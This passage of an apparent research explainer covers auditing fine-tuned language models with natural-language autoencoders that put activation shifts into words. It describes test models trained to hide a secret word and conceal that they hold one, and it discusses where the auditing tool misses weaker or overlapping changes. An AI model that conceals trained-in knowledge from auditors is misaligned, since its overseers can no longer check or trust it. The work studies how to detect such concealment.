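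These results don't directly answer the question about activations. A model computes its logits by normalising the last layer's activation and multiplying it by a matrix, so two changes that overlap at the middle layer might still raise the logits of different tokens. The method also ignores tokens whose logits fall, so it could find a change that works mainly by suppressing tokens only if the logits of some other tokens rose as a result. Terseness might be especially hard to find, because its clearest effect may be to end a reply sooner, which would hardly show in the first 30 tokens of a web page.

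### Describing shifts in words

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models trained together, one to turn an activation into a short written description and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Unlike a list of tokens or a fixed dictionary, the description can in principle express any concept. But the autoencoder was originally trained on single activations, so *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* first examines whether it can handle sums and differences of activations.

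The researchers used word analogies, in the style of king − man + woman ≈ queen. They recorded an activation for each word in four models, then combined them as

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The answer might have come from the third word alone, since "woman" could suggest "queen", so they also looked at only the analogies where descriptions of the third word never mentioned the answer. The success rate was still 77% to 82%.

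This is good evidence that the tool preserves addition and subtraction of activations within one model, but not that fine-tuning changes add, because the researchers made the combined vector by adding the parts themselves. When a company makes two changes to one model, the joint shift may include an interaction term, and even a perfect description of that shift wouldn't show which part came from which change.

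The tool was trained only on the original model, so it may work less well on a fine-tuned one. The researchers measured how much of the variation in activations remained after the tool converted them into words and back. For lightly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models, reconstruction was as good as before or better, and for Gemma models it fell only slightly on prompts related to the fine-tuning. In Llama-3.3-70B, the share of variation preserved fell by 0.31 on such prompts and by 0.08 on neutral ones. For a Qwen model with further training on over 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, the original tool was unusable. A company's model with many changes could fall anywhere between these cases, so the researchers suggest measuring how far its activations have moved before relying on the tool.

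*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports descriptions of the differences between each original model and 20 versions of it, each trained on the secret-word game with a different word. The descriptions named the secret word for most versions, even on neutral prompts. They worked best at positions before the user's message, where activations don't depend on what the user writes, so the auditor wouldn't need to guess a suitable prompt. But some words, especially "book", appeared in the descriptions of nearly every version, so she would have to compare her results with those for other fine-tuned models.

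On three models with emergent misalignment, agents using the tool's descriptions averaged a grade of 2.67, worse than the 3.55 for the older Activation Difference Lens but better than the 1.80 for an agent that could only ask questions. Most descriptions began with a text's style or format and mentioned its subject only in passing, and the agents tended to take the recurring format as the main finding.

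The secret-word models also provide weak evidence about what might happen with several changes. Each had learned both a word and the habit of concealing it. In three of the four original models, the descriptions that named the word mostly came from different positions than those that mentioned hints or secrecy. The researchers suggest that one concept may crowd out the other in a short description. If so, the auditor should read descriptions from many positions before concluding that a change is absent.

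The tool also rescales every vector to the same length before describing it. If two changes shift activations in perpendicular directions, one three times as far as the other, the weaker change makes up only 10% of the combined vector's squared length, and the description may leave it out.

Further training can make the problem worse. When the researchers rewarded the Qwen tool for naming the secret word, its naming rate for new models rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, but its mentions of concealment fell by 9 percentage points on average. In Gemma-3-12B, naming improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and mentions of concealment rose. Every model in the study hid only one word. Training a model to hide two unrelated words would test more directly whether descriptions can recover both.
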